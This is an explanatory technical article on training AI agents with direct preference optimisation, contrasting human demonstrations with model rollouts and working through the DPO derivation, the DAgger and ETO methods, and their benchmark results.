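# Training AI agents to choose actions with direct preference optimisation on human and model trajectories

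## From imitating people to comparing their actions with the model's

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of outputs. Each pair has a better output (chosen) and a worse one (rejected), and training makes the chosen output more probable relative to the rejected one. Researchers first used DPO on written answers such as summaries and chat replies. Since about 2024 they have also used it to train AI agents, which are models that browse the web, call software tools, operate a computer, drive a car or move a robot. An agent's outputs are actions, so each pair compares two actions or two whole attempts at a task.

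An easy way to get such pairs is to take the better action from a person and the worse one from the model. Developers often already have recordings of people doing tasks, which they use to train agents by imitation, and they can generate the model's attempts with little effort. Nobody has to compare the actions, but the method assumes that the person's action was better.

### An agent that adds a bookmark

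Suppose a user has a shop's product page open in a browser and tells an agent to bookmark it. The agent receives a screenshot and can click, type or press keys. Its *state* when it acts consists of the instruction, the history so far and the latest screenshot. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) also defines the state as the whole history of the interaction. The same screenshot is therefore part of a different state after two failed attempts, and the model may well respond differently.

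An *action* is one decision, such as clicking the star in the address bar, or clicking "Done" in the small box that then opens. Many agents write a line or two of reasoning before they act, and *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) counts that text as part of the action. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt. It is called a *rollout* if the model produced it by acting, and a *demonstration* if a person, or an expert standing in for a person, produced it for the model to learn from.

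The *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. Say the shop's page also carries a heart-shaped "save" button, which puts the product on the shop's wish list and leaves the browser's bookmarks alone. In the opening state the policy might give the heart a probability of 0.40, the star 0.35, a keyboard shortcut that also adds a bookmark 0.15, and everything else 0.10 together. The probability of a whole trajectory's actions is the product of the single probabilities:

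π(trajectory) = π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t and sₜ is the state in which the agent took it. The screenshots contribute no factors because the browser, not the policy, produces them.

### What imitation leaves out

The usual way to train an agent from demonstrations is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which for agents is the same thing as behaviour cloning. Training adjusts the model so that the demonstrated actions become more probable, by making this quantity small:

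loss = −[log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)]

SFT can greatly improve a weak agent. Song and colleagues used it to raise the average reward of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, from 17.9 to 63.1 out of 100 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. A few of the demonstrations came from people and the rest from GPT-4.

SFT doesn't show the model which of its own likely actions are wrong. A demonstration of the bookmark task contains a click on the star. Training on it raises the probability of that click, and since probabilities sum to one, the other actions become less likely overall. The loss lowers the probabilities of clicking the heart and using the keyboard shortcut according to how likely each was, regardless of whether it works. Nothing in the data marks the heart as a mistake and the shortcut as a good alternative. The model's most likely error never appears in the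 demonstrations, because the people who recorded them did not make it.

SFT has another weakness, which appears only over several steps. Suppose the agent clicks the heart and the shop opens a login window. No demonstrator clicked the heart, so SFT gave the agent no example of what to do in that window. Its next action is more likely to be wrong, and may take it even further from the states in the demonstrations. This problem is called *compounding error*, and its classic statement is in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell.

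In the worst case, an agent's expected loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Suppose the agent errs with probability ε at each step while in familiar situations, and that after one error every later step goes wrong too. In a task of T steps, an error at step t then spoils T − t + 1 steps. Summing over all the steps at which the first error could occur gives an expected loss of at most ε × T(T + 1)/2. With an error rate of 2 per cent, this bound is 1.1 spoiled steps in a task of 10 and 4.2 in a task of 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. If each error spoiled only its own step, the figures would be 0.2 and 0.4. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to recover after a mistake.

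That is a worst case, and an agent that closes the login window loses only a step or two, but today's agents do drift. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two coding agents after SFT on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the expert was a stronger model rather than a person. They generated 50 rollouts per model on ten bug-fixing tasks, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and measured how far the agents' vectors lay from the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then kept rising. This increase does not by itself prove that the later actions were worse, since an agent that fixes the bug by another sound route also moves away from the expert.

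Li and colleagues come closer to showing harm. They revived DAgger (dataset aggregation), the remedy that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell had proposed. In DAgger, the learner takes some of the actions, and the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each state reached, including states the learner's mistakes lead to. The student was a model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was a larger coding model. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the student solved 22.9 per cent of tasks after ordinary SFT on the teacher's trajectories and 27.3 per cent after training with DAgger. Both versions learned by imitating the same teacher, so the gain most likely came from the range of states that the training covered.

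In theory, DAgger makes the error grow linearly with the task's length instead of quadratically. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can beat the quadratic rate in the worst case, even if it can query the expert while learning. The two results are compatible because the linear rate depends on the expert being able to recover easily from the learner's mistakes. This is possible when the agent opens a login window that a person can close with one click, but not when it makes a payment that the shop will not refund.

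DAgger trains the student on a wider range of states, but it is still imitation. The loss uses the expert's action in each state and does not include the student's own wrong action. A *preference pair* includes both, as two actions or trajectories for the same task, with one marked chosen and the other rejected.

### From judged clips to inferred preferences

Training from comparisons is older than language-model agents. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing agents tasks that people can recognise but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a robot's backflip. They showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's own behaviour and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers. This is a network that scores behaviour, trained to give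 a higher total score to the clip a person would probably prefer. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn a high score. Contractors typically answered each query in three to five seconds, and whole experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

A year later, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added preference labels that needed no human annotator. They had human demonstrations of nine Atari games. In some of their runs, they paired each early clip of the agent with a random clip from a demonstration and automatically labelled the human clip as preferred. The extra labels helped in Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent exploring by itself rarely finds the reward. They made no significant difference in most of the other games. In Breakout they hurt performance, because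 the demonstrators played poorly and never used the strongest tactic, tunnelling behind the wall of bricks. Such labels assume that human trajectories are always preferable to the agent's, as a later survey, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), points out, and the Breakout result shows that this assumption can be false.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which showed that a simple loss on the pairs can replace both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. This made preference training much lighter, with two models in memory instead of the older procedure's four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In the standard recipe, the model produces both outputs and people say which they prefer, as with the clips of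 2017. However, the loss needs only a chosen output and a rejected one, and it works the same way whoever produced them.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which treats the answers in an existing SFT dataset as chosen and the model's own answers to the same prompts as rejected, then repeats the process with the improved model. The loss rewards whatever separates the two sources, which need not be quality. With 50,000 prompts and no new labels, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further SFT on the same dataset brought little or no gain. The chosen answers, which Chen and colleagues describe as human, came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's Turbo models. The experiment therefore compared a stronger model's answers with a weaker model's.

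Researchers began applying DPO to agents at about the same time. *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (2023) combined DAgger with DPO to train an agent that acts on visual input, using a language model as the expert. A few months later, Song and colleagues paired expert trajectories with the failed rollouts of an SFT-trained agent in web shopping, simulated science experiments and household tasks. The expert trajectories included a few human recordings, GPT-4's runs on the shopping site, and the output of a search algorithm in the science environment. GPT-4 added reasoning text to trajectories that lacked it.

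The literature does not reliably distinguish human data from model data. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has separate categories for expert-annotated trajectories, which it calls human-curated, and trajectories generated by a strong model, yet it lists the work of Song and colleagues as human-curated. To find out what human data adds, a reader has to check who produced the preferred examples in each study, and very often it was a model. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most of the popular preference datasets for language models now consist of model outputs judged by a leading model. In the preference data for the open model Olmo 3, the chosen answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family.

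### Demonstrating, correcting and judging

A person can contribute to a preference pair in three ways. One is to demonstrate the whole task. For example, the person clicks the star, then "Done". Later, without the person seeing it, the model tries the same task and clicks the heart, and the trainer pairs the two trajectories.

Another method is to correct a single step. The person watches the agent work, sees it click the heart, and supplies the click on the star for that same state. This directs the person's effort to the steps the model gets wrong, and DPO can use the replaced action as the rejected one. Recent studies mostly use a stronger model to make the corrections. In *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025), a teacher model replaces the student's first wrong action and the student then continues alone. *Beyond Corrected Actions*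 (2026) compares training on corrected actions with training on written critiques, using 16 rollouts per task in which an expert has annotated every turn.

A judge looks at two attempts by the model and says which is better, so the judge doesn't need to be able to perform the task. But if both attempts click the heart, the comparison gives the model no example of clicking the star. People also make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that an answer was random when modelling people's answers. In three of the nine games that Ibarz and colleagues tested, agents trained on human judgements did clearly worse than agents trained on automatic labels based on the true score.

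Only the judge states a preference. A demonstrator or a corrector acts, and the trainer infers the preference from who acted. The inference is safer for a correction, because the corrector saw what the model did and chose to step in. For a demonstration, it rests only on the expectation that people generally do the task better than the model. Suppose the person adds the bookmark by clicking the star and the model adds it with the keyboard shortcut. A trainer who labels actions by who took them will mark the shortcut as rejected, and training will then push the model away from a correct action.

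## How a comparison between two actions changes which one the agent takes

This example returns to the opening state of the bookmark task, with simpler numbers than before. After SFT, the agent clicks the star with probability 0.2, clicks the heart with 0.6 and uses the keyboard shortcut with 0.2. A person clicked the star in this state and the model clicked the heart, so the trainer marks the star as chosen and the heart as rejected.

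A short derivation of DPO's loss for this pair starts with an unobservable reward and ends with a formula that contains only probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss for a prompt and two written answers, and Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* works through every line of the algebra. The derivation is the same for agents, with a state in place of the prompt and actions in place of the answers.

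### A reward behind the preference

The derivation assumes that every action a in a state s has a reward r(s, a), a number for how good the action is. It also assumes that rewards determine how often people prefer one action to another, according to a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = exp r(s, a⁺) / [exp r(s, a⁺) + exp r(s, a⁻)] = σ(r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻))

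Here a⁺ is the chosen action and a⁻ the rejected one. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50 per cent when the two actions have equal rewards, 73 per cent when the reward for a⁺ is higher by 1, and 90 per cent when it is higher by 2.2.

This *Bradley-Terry model* limits which preferences a set of rewards can fit. The difference between two actions' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other, so these log-odds must add across comparisons. If people prefer the star to the shortcut 73 per cent of the time, and the shortcut to the heart 73 per cent of the time, the model requires them to prefer the star to the heart 88 per cent of the time. If they actually prefer it 99 per cent of the time, no set of rewards fits, even though the three preferences give a consistent order. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026)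 prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that a larger network cannot remove this kind of error.

### The best policy for a given reward

Suppose for a moment that the rewards are known. A policy that always took the action with the highest reward would exploit every error in the reward estimates and lose all variety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model that trainers usually make after SFT. The aim is to maximise

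Σ π(a | s) r(s, a) − β Σ π(a | s) log[π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

where both sums run over all possible actions and the logarithms are natural. The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. *Beta* (β) sets the price of moving away.

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise. Writing r/β as log exp(r/β) then brings everything under one logarithm:

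Σ π(a | s) log{π(a | s) / [π_ref(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β)]}

The expression in square brackets would be a policy if its values summed to one over all the actions. To make them do so, divide each by their total, which is the *partition function* Z(s) = Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β). The result is

π_opt(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π_opt, minus log Z(s). The term log Z(s) does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best policy.

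The best policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the star and the shortcut each have a reward of 1, because both add the bookmark, and the heart has a reward of 0. With β at 1, the best policy gives the star 0.32, the heart 0.36 and the shortcut 0.32, so the penalty is strong enough to keep the heart the most likely action. With β at 0.1, the heart falls below 0.0001 and the other two get almost exactly 0.5 each.

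Z(s) is a sum over all possible actions, so it is easy to compute when there are three. But an agent that writes a line of reasoning before each click has far too many possible actions to sum over.

### How the partition function cancels

DPO avoids the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = β log[π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] + β log Z(s)

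The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both actions belong to the same state, so β log Z(s) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains is a probability of preference that depends only on the best policy and the reference. DPO puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt and adjusts it until the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. For one pair, that means minimising

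loss = −log σ(β log[π(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s)] − β log[π(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s)])

Each of the two terms inside σ is an *implicit reward*, and their difference is the *margin*.

The partition function cancels because both actions are taken in the same state. If the person had clicked the star on one page and the model had clicked the heart on another, the two partition functions would differ and would not cancel. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) applies this loss to single actions. It takes the chosen action from an expert demonstration and the rejected one from the student model in the same state. The reference model is a frozen copy of the student after SFT.

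An action usually consists of several tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. The action's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Agentic-DPO* sums over only the action's tokens, not the state's. It also scales β by length, because long actions could otherwise dominate short ones by having more tokens. When the pair consists of whole trajectories, the sums run over many steps.

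### The three actions after training

Suppose training changes the probability of choosing the star to 0.5 and the heart to 0.3, and leaves the shortcut at 0.2. With β at 0.1, a common default, the implicit rewards are as follows.

| Action | Reference | After training | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star (chosen) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.092 |
| Heart (rejected) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.069 |
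| Shortcut (not in the pair) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The margin is 0.161, which gives a modelled preference of 54 per cent for the star and a loss of 0.616. Before training, the policy equalled the reference, so the margin was 0, the modelled preference was 50 per cent and the loss was 0.693.

The loss has changed little, but the most likely action has switched from the heart to the star. The heart used to be three times as likely as the star, and the star is now more likely by five to three. An agent that samples its actions now clicks the star in half of its attempts instead of a fifth, and an agent that always takes its most likely action now always clicks the star instead of the heart. The margin is small only because β shrinks it. The odds of the star against the heart have risen fivefold, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, which β multiplies by 0.1 to give a margin of 0.16.

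The implicit reward can also rank the pair correctly while the agent still favours the wrong action. If training had stopped with the star at 0.3 and the heart at 0.5, the margin would be positive, at 0.059, but the agent would still click the heart more often than anything else. As Wills and colleagues point out, the ranking compares changes in probability relative to the reference, so it doesn't show which action is now more probable.

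A model can rank two actions correctly and still fail to produce the better one. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on synthetic pairs of routes through a network. The chosen route visited every point once and returned to its start, and the rejected route did not. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of the pairs correctly, but the model produced no correct routes. A trainer who tracks only the share of correctly ranked pairs may therefore miss that the agent still takes the wrong action.

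### What each update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair acts on the model. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is

−β × σ(r̂(s, a⁻) − r̂(s, a⁺)) × [∇ log π(a⁺ | s) − ∇ log π(a⁻ | s)]

Training moves the model's parameters against the gradient. The square brackets give the direction, which is up for the log-probability of the chosen action and down for that of the rejected one. The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1, and it equals one minus the modelled preference for the chosen action. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints the weight with the two signs swapped, but the main text has it right.)

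In the example, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.46 by the time the star leads. If updates from other pairs had pushed this pair's margin to −2.2, the weight would be 0.9. So the loss pushes hardest on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and only a little on pairs with a large positive margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make a language model degenerate. A plausible reason is that a log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted loss can keep pushing the rejected output's log-probability down at full strength.

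"Wrongly" again refers to the implicit reward. At the start of training, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether the model gave the rejected action a probability of 0.6 or 0.01. The weight therefore depends only on how much each pair's margin has changed since training began, not on how likely the model was to take the rejected action at the start.

### When the same side always wins

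A modelled preference of 54 per cent seems low for a pair in which the person was plainly right, but raising it to 90 per cent requires a margin of 2.2. With β at 0.1, the odds of the star against the heart must then grow by a factor of about e^22, or 3.5 billion.

| Modelled preference | Margin | Growth in the odds (β = 0.1) | Weight of the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none | 0.50 |
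| 54% | 0.16 | 5 times | 0.46 |
| 67% | 0.69 | 1,024 times | 0.33 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 59,049 times | 0.25 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.5 billion times | 0.10 |

Whether the policy keeps moving down this table depends on the labels. If many people judged the pair and 54 per cent of them preferred the star, the updates from the two sets of labels would cancel out at a margin of 0.16. Wills and colleagues prove that, in general, the best margin is the logarithm of the odds in the labels. If every label favours the same action, that margin is infinite, so the policy keeps moving.

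A trainer who always marks the person's action as chosen produces such labels. No comparison favours the other action, and the weight shrinks but never reaches zero. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best policy then gives the losing action a probability of zero, whatever the value of β, so β no longer limits how far the policy can move from the reference, as it should. In the paper's toy problem, which had three actions and one comparison for each pair, one action beat both others. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put all the probability on that action at every value of β tested.

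The older procedure, which uses a separate reward model, has some protection against this. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that in practice trainers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite and the KL penalty effective. Their own remedy, IPO, sets a finite target of 1/(2β) for the change in each pair's log-odds. With β at 0.1 the target is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148. The star would end up about 50 times as likely as the heart, and any further change would increase the loss.

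In practice, DPO training stops long before the limit, so the final policy depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β. But each comparison pushes the policy in the same direction throughout training, so a wrong label, such as one that rejects the working shortcut, does more damage the longer training runs.

### Only differences count

The star's implicit reward of 0.092 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other actions in the same state. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every action in a state changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. With β at 0.1, for example, adding 1 to every reward multiplies each action's term by e^10, and dividing by the partition function Z(s) cancels that factor. A pair of wrong actions therefore trains the model in the same way as a pair with one right action, and makes the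 less bad action more likely. A trainer cannot compare implicit rewards between states, because each state has its own unknown Z(s).

The pair also does not determine the shortcut's probability, because its loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of the star's probability to the heart's. A policy with the star at 0.05, the heart at 0.03 and the shortcut at 0.92 has the same ratio as the trained policy in the example, and so the same margin and loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, also using three actions, point out that infinitely many policies fit the comparisons equally well under their own loss if the comparisons leave one action out.

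Which of these policies training reaches depends on how the model's parameters determine the action probabilities. In the simplest case, every action has its own adjustable score. Each update raises the star's score, lowers the heart's by the same amount and leaves the shortcut's unchanged. A fivefold change in the odds then gives probabilities of 0.49, 0.29 and 0.22, close to those in the example. In a neural network, the same parameters produce all the probabilities, so an update can also change the probabilities of actions outside the pair. Even the chosen action can become less likely while the margin grows, a problem known as *likelihood displacement*.

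### What happens at run time

Training uses the comparison to change the policy's parameters. Afterwards, the trainer can delete the reference policy and the pairs. When a user asks for a bookmark, the agent reads the state and samples an action from its policy, as it did after SFT. It doesn't compare actions or compute a reward. Any increase in the probability of choosing the star comes from the changed parameters.

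An agent can also use the implicit reward to rank candidate actions before it takes one. In *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model with 1.3 billion parameters to do this ranking. The agent explored many continuations of each task in a tree search, and the preferred actions in the training data were those on the path with the highest reward from the environment, so no person had to select them. At run time, the agent sampled five candidate actions at each step and took the one with the highest implicit reward under the small model.

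On WebShop, using a ranking model to choose among candidate actions raised the average reward of an agent built on Phi-3-mini from 0.30 to 0.61 out of 1. Using seven candidates raised it only to 0.63. Although the ranking model had learned from the smaller agent's actions, it also raised GPT-4-turbo's reward from 0.58 to 0.64. The drawback is that the agent has to generate all the candidates at every step.

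*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that the implicit reward consistently ranks outputs less accurately than a separately trained reward model. Razin and colleagues trace the difference to the implicit reward's reliance on exact wording. They wrote a few answers that agreed with a statement and a few that disagreed, and trained models to prefer the agreeing ones. When they paraphrased the answers, the implicit reward ranked about 2 per cent of the pairs correctly, while an explicit reward model trained on the same original answers ranked all of them correctly. The implicit reward did as well as the explicit one or better when the subject changed, such as from chat to mathematics or code. An agent that ranks candidate actions by implicit reward might still misrank a familiar click when its reasoning text describes the click in new words.

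The reference policy can also distort the ranking. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the implicit reward is undefined for an output to which the reference gives zero probability, and poorly calibrated where that probability is very small. Human actions are prone to this problem because a person may do something the model almost never would. If training raises the probability of such an action from 0.0001 to 0.001, its implicit reward is 0.23, more than twice the star's, although the agent would take the action only once in a thousand attempts. Training on the human actions first, with SFT, makes such cases rarer. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues had no suitable SFT model for dialogue, so they fine-tuned one on the chosen answers and used it as the reference.

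## Pairing whole human trajectories with failed model trajectories

In the bookmark example, the person and the model click on the same page. A recording of a person doing a whole task rarely allows such a direct comparison. Once the model clicks something the person did not, the two see different pages, and their later actions belong to different states. A simple solution is to treat each complete attempt as one output and compare the attempts. Song and colleagues did this in 2024 with Exploration-Based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), which several later methods use as a baseline.

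### How ETO builds its pairs

ETO begins with SFT on expert trajectories, then repeats four steps:

1. The agent attempts each training task once.
2. The environment gives the attempt a final reward between 0 and 1. WebShop, for example, checks how well the purchased product matches the request.
3. The trainer pairs the attempt with the expert trajectory for the same task and marks the one with the higher reward as chosen. If the rewards are equal, the trainer discards the pair.
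4. DPO trains the agent on the remaining pairs. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the agent from the start of the round.

When computing a trajectory's probability, the trainer masks the environment's replies, such as product descriptions, and counts only the action tokens.

ETO labels trajectories by their reward, so the model's trajectory is not always the rejected one. If the person adds a bookmark with the star and the model adds it with the keyboard shortcut, both earn the full reward and the trainer drops the pair. The model's trajectory can also be the chosen one, since some of the expert trajectories were imperfect.

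The experts differed between the three test environments.

| Environment | Training tasks | Average expert steps | Source of the expert actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (shopping) | 1,938 | 4.9 | A few people, plus GPT-4 runs with a reward above 0.7 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 1,483 | 14.4 | Search algorithms supplied with the environment |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 3,321 | 10.1 | People, according to the paper's appendix |

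According to the appendix, ALFWorld provides "a few" human trajectories, which is hard to reconcile with the 3,321 training tasks. ETO is therefore at best a partial test of human data.

### Results with Llama-2-7B

Song and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing training methods. The table shows average rewards out of 100. RFT (rejection sampling fine-tuning) adds the agent's own successful rollouts to the expert data and repeats SFT. PPO is a standard online reinforcement learning algorithm.

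| Test set | SFT | RFT | PPO | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 63.1 | 63.6 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 67.4 | 71.6 | 59.4 | 73.8 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 53.0 | 54.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 60.0 | 62.9 | 22.1 | 68.6 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 67.2 | 66.4 | 29.1 | 72.4 |

RFT is the most informative comparison, because it also uses the agent's rollouts but ignores the failures. ETO beats it on every test set. The largest gain is 10.7 points on the unseen ScienceWorld tasks, which are variations on the training tasks, such as boiling lead instead of water. No person supplied any of the actions behind this gain. The share of these tasks that the agent fully completed rose less, from 73.5 per cent after SFT to 78.2 per cent after ETO, so much of the gain in reward probably came from partial credit for subgoals. On the unseen ALFWorld tasks, the 5.2-point gain over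 SFT is only seven more tasks out of 134, so chance could explain some of it.

One WebShop example shows the kind of mistake ETO can correct. A user wants a hair growth treatment in the "3pc" option for less than 40 dollars. The agent trained only with SFT searches, opens a suitable product and buys it without selecting the option, earning a reward of 0.5. After ETO, the agent opens the same product and selects "3pcs" before buying it, earning a reward of 1.

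*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer Qwen2.5 models and expert trajectories from GPT-4o, and found smaller gains. It averaged scores over ALFWorld, WebShop and a database-query benchmark, with three runs per method. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.9 after SFT, 62.2 after RFT and 63.5 after ETO. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 52.0, 53.8 and 55.4. For both models, RFT gave about half of ETO's improvement over SFT without using rejected trajectories. On WebShop, the smaller model's average reward stayed at 56.6 after ETO, although the share of tasks it fully completed rose from 26 to 28 per cent.

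### More rounds, no SFT and single steps

A second round of ETO helped on WebShop and ScienceWorld, but performance declined from the third round onward. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and the next two left the agent worse than after SFT. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, because every round reuses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

The changing reference policy may also contribute. ETO replaces it with the latest agent at the start of each round. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that this lets the policy drift further from the original SFT model each time, while a fixed reference holds it near. Drift is not always harmful, however, since the version that drifted did better in their experiments on problems like those in training.

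In another test, Song and colleagues removed the expert. They skipped SFT and trained the original Llama-2 model on pairs of its own WebShop attempts, again labelled by reward. Its score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. RFT alone raised the original model's score to 48.4, and RFT followed by ETO raised it to 51.2. Because the experiment removed the expert from both the SFT and the pairs, it can't show which removal mattered more. But the result is consistent with DPO using only the differences within pairs, while imitating successes gives the model a more useful starting point.

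The worst result came from pairs of single actions. The trainer replayed the expert's trajectory up to some step, let the agent finish the task from there, and used the final reward to judge the agent's next action against the expert's. With the settings that had worked for whole trajectories, WebShop reward fell to 8.3. A learning rate ten times lower and a beta of 0.5 instead of 0.1 raised it to 62.8, slightly below SFT. Mixing single-action pairs with whole-trajectory pairs gave 64.3. Song and colleagues suspect that one final reward doesn't measure the quality of a single action accurately enough. Later step-level methods did better by averaging the rewards from several rollouts.

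### Why the single-state derivation does not carry over

The single-state formula for an action's reward contains the partition function Z(s), which cancels only if both actions are taken in the same state. Suppose a person finishes a task in five steps and the model fails after fifteen. Applying the formula at every step gives five partition functions for the person's trajectory and fifteen for the model's. Only the first state is certain to be the same in both, so four terms can remain for the person and fourteen for the model.

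The formula also includes only the immediate reward. Clicking the star earns nothing until the agent clicks "Done", so a policy that maximised only this reward would rank the star no higher than the heart.

Song and colleagues avoid the sum by treating the whole trajectory as a single answer to the instruction, with one partition function per instruction. This would be correct if the agent controlled the entire trajectory. But the best policy in DPO's derivation makes high-reward trajectories more probable, which can mean making favourable replies from the website more probable, and an agent cannot do this when the replies are partly random.

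### How the state values cancel

A proper derivation replaces the immediate reward with a measure of future prospects. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked it out for language models, treating each token as an action. Let V(s) be the value of a state: the most reward the agent can expect from there on, after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If each action leads to exactly one next state, the best policy satisfies

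β log[π_opt(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ)] = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The implicit reward of an action is thus its immediate reward plus the change in the agent's prospects. Over a whole trajectory, the value of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These values cancel, and the value at the end is zero, which leaves

sum of implicit rewards = total reward − V(s₁)

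Both trajectories start in s₁, so V(s₁) cancels too when DPO compares them.

Suppose the value is 0.4 in the opening state of the bookmark task, 0.9 after a click on the star and 0.1 after a click on the heart. The person's click on the star has an implicit reward of 0.5. "Done" earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, so its implicit reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the sum is 0.6. The model's click on the heart has an implicit reward of −0.3. Giving up then adds −0.1, for a sum of −0.4. The margin is 1, which is the difference between the two total rewards. It would still be 1 if the model had visited thirteen more pages before giving up, because the values of those pages would cancel in the sum.

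The loss ETO uses is sound for trajectories of different lengths if both start in the same state, both run to the end, and the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way. The last condition always holds for text generation, because the next state is the old text plus one token, but for agents it depends on the environment.

The theory describes the best policy but does not guarantee that training will find it. The loss constrains only the sum of the implicit rewards. Swapping the person's implicit rewards of 0.5 and 0.1 would leave the loss unchanged but give most of the credit to "Done". *TokenRatio* (2026) similarly criticises methods that spread one sequence-level comparison over the steps, because they leave the best choice in each state implicit.

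Rafailov and colleagues have some evidence that DPO can assign credit to the right parts of a response. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries, then inserted a wrong salary and a wrong job level into a correct summary. The model's implicit reward dropped at the two errors and changed little elsewhere. But they offer this as a qualitative example, and a summary is much shorter than many agent trajectories.

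### What luck does to the labels

Xiong and colleagues derived the same result for agents that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code, but also kept track of randomness. If the environment can respond in several ways, the value of the next state may differ from what the agent could expect when it acted. An extra term then remains:

total reward = sum of implicit rewards + V(s₁) + luck

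Luck is the sum of these differences over all the steps. The terms don't cancel between two trajectories, because one may be luckier than the other. With probability at least 0.9, luck is at most four times the square root of the summed variances, so it can grow as the agent takes more steps with uncertain results.

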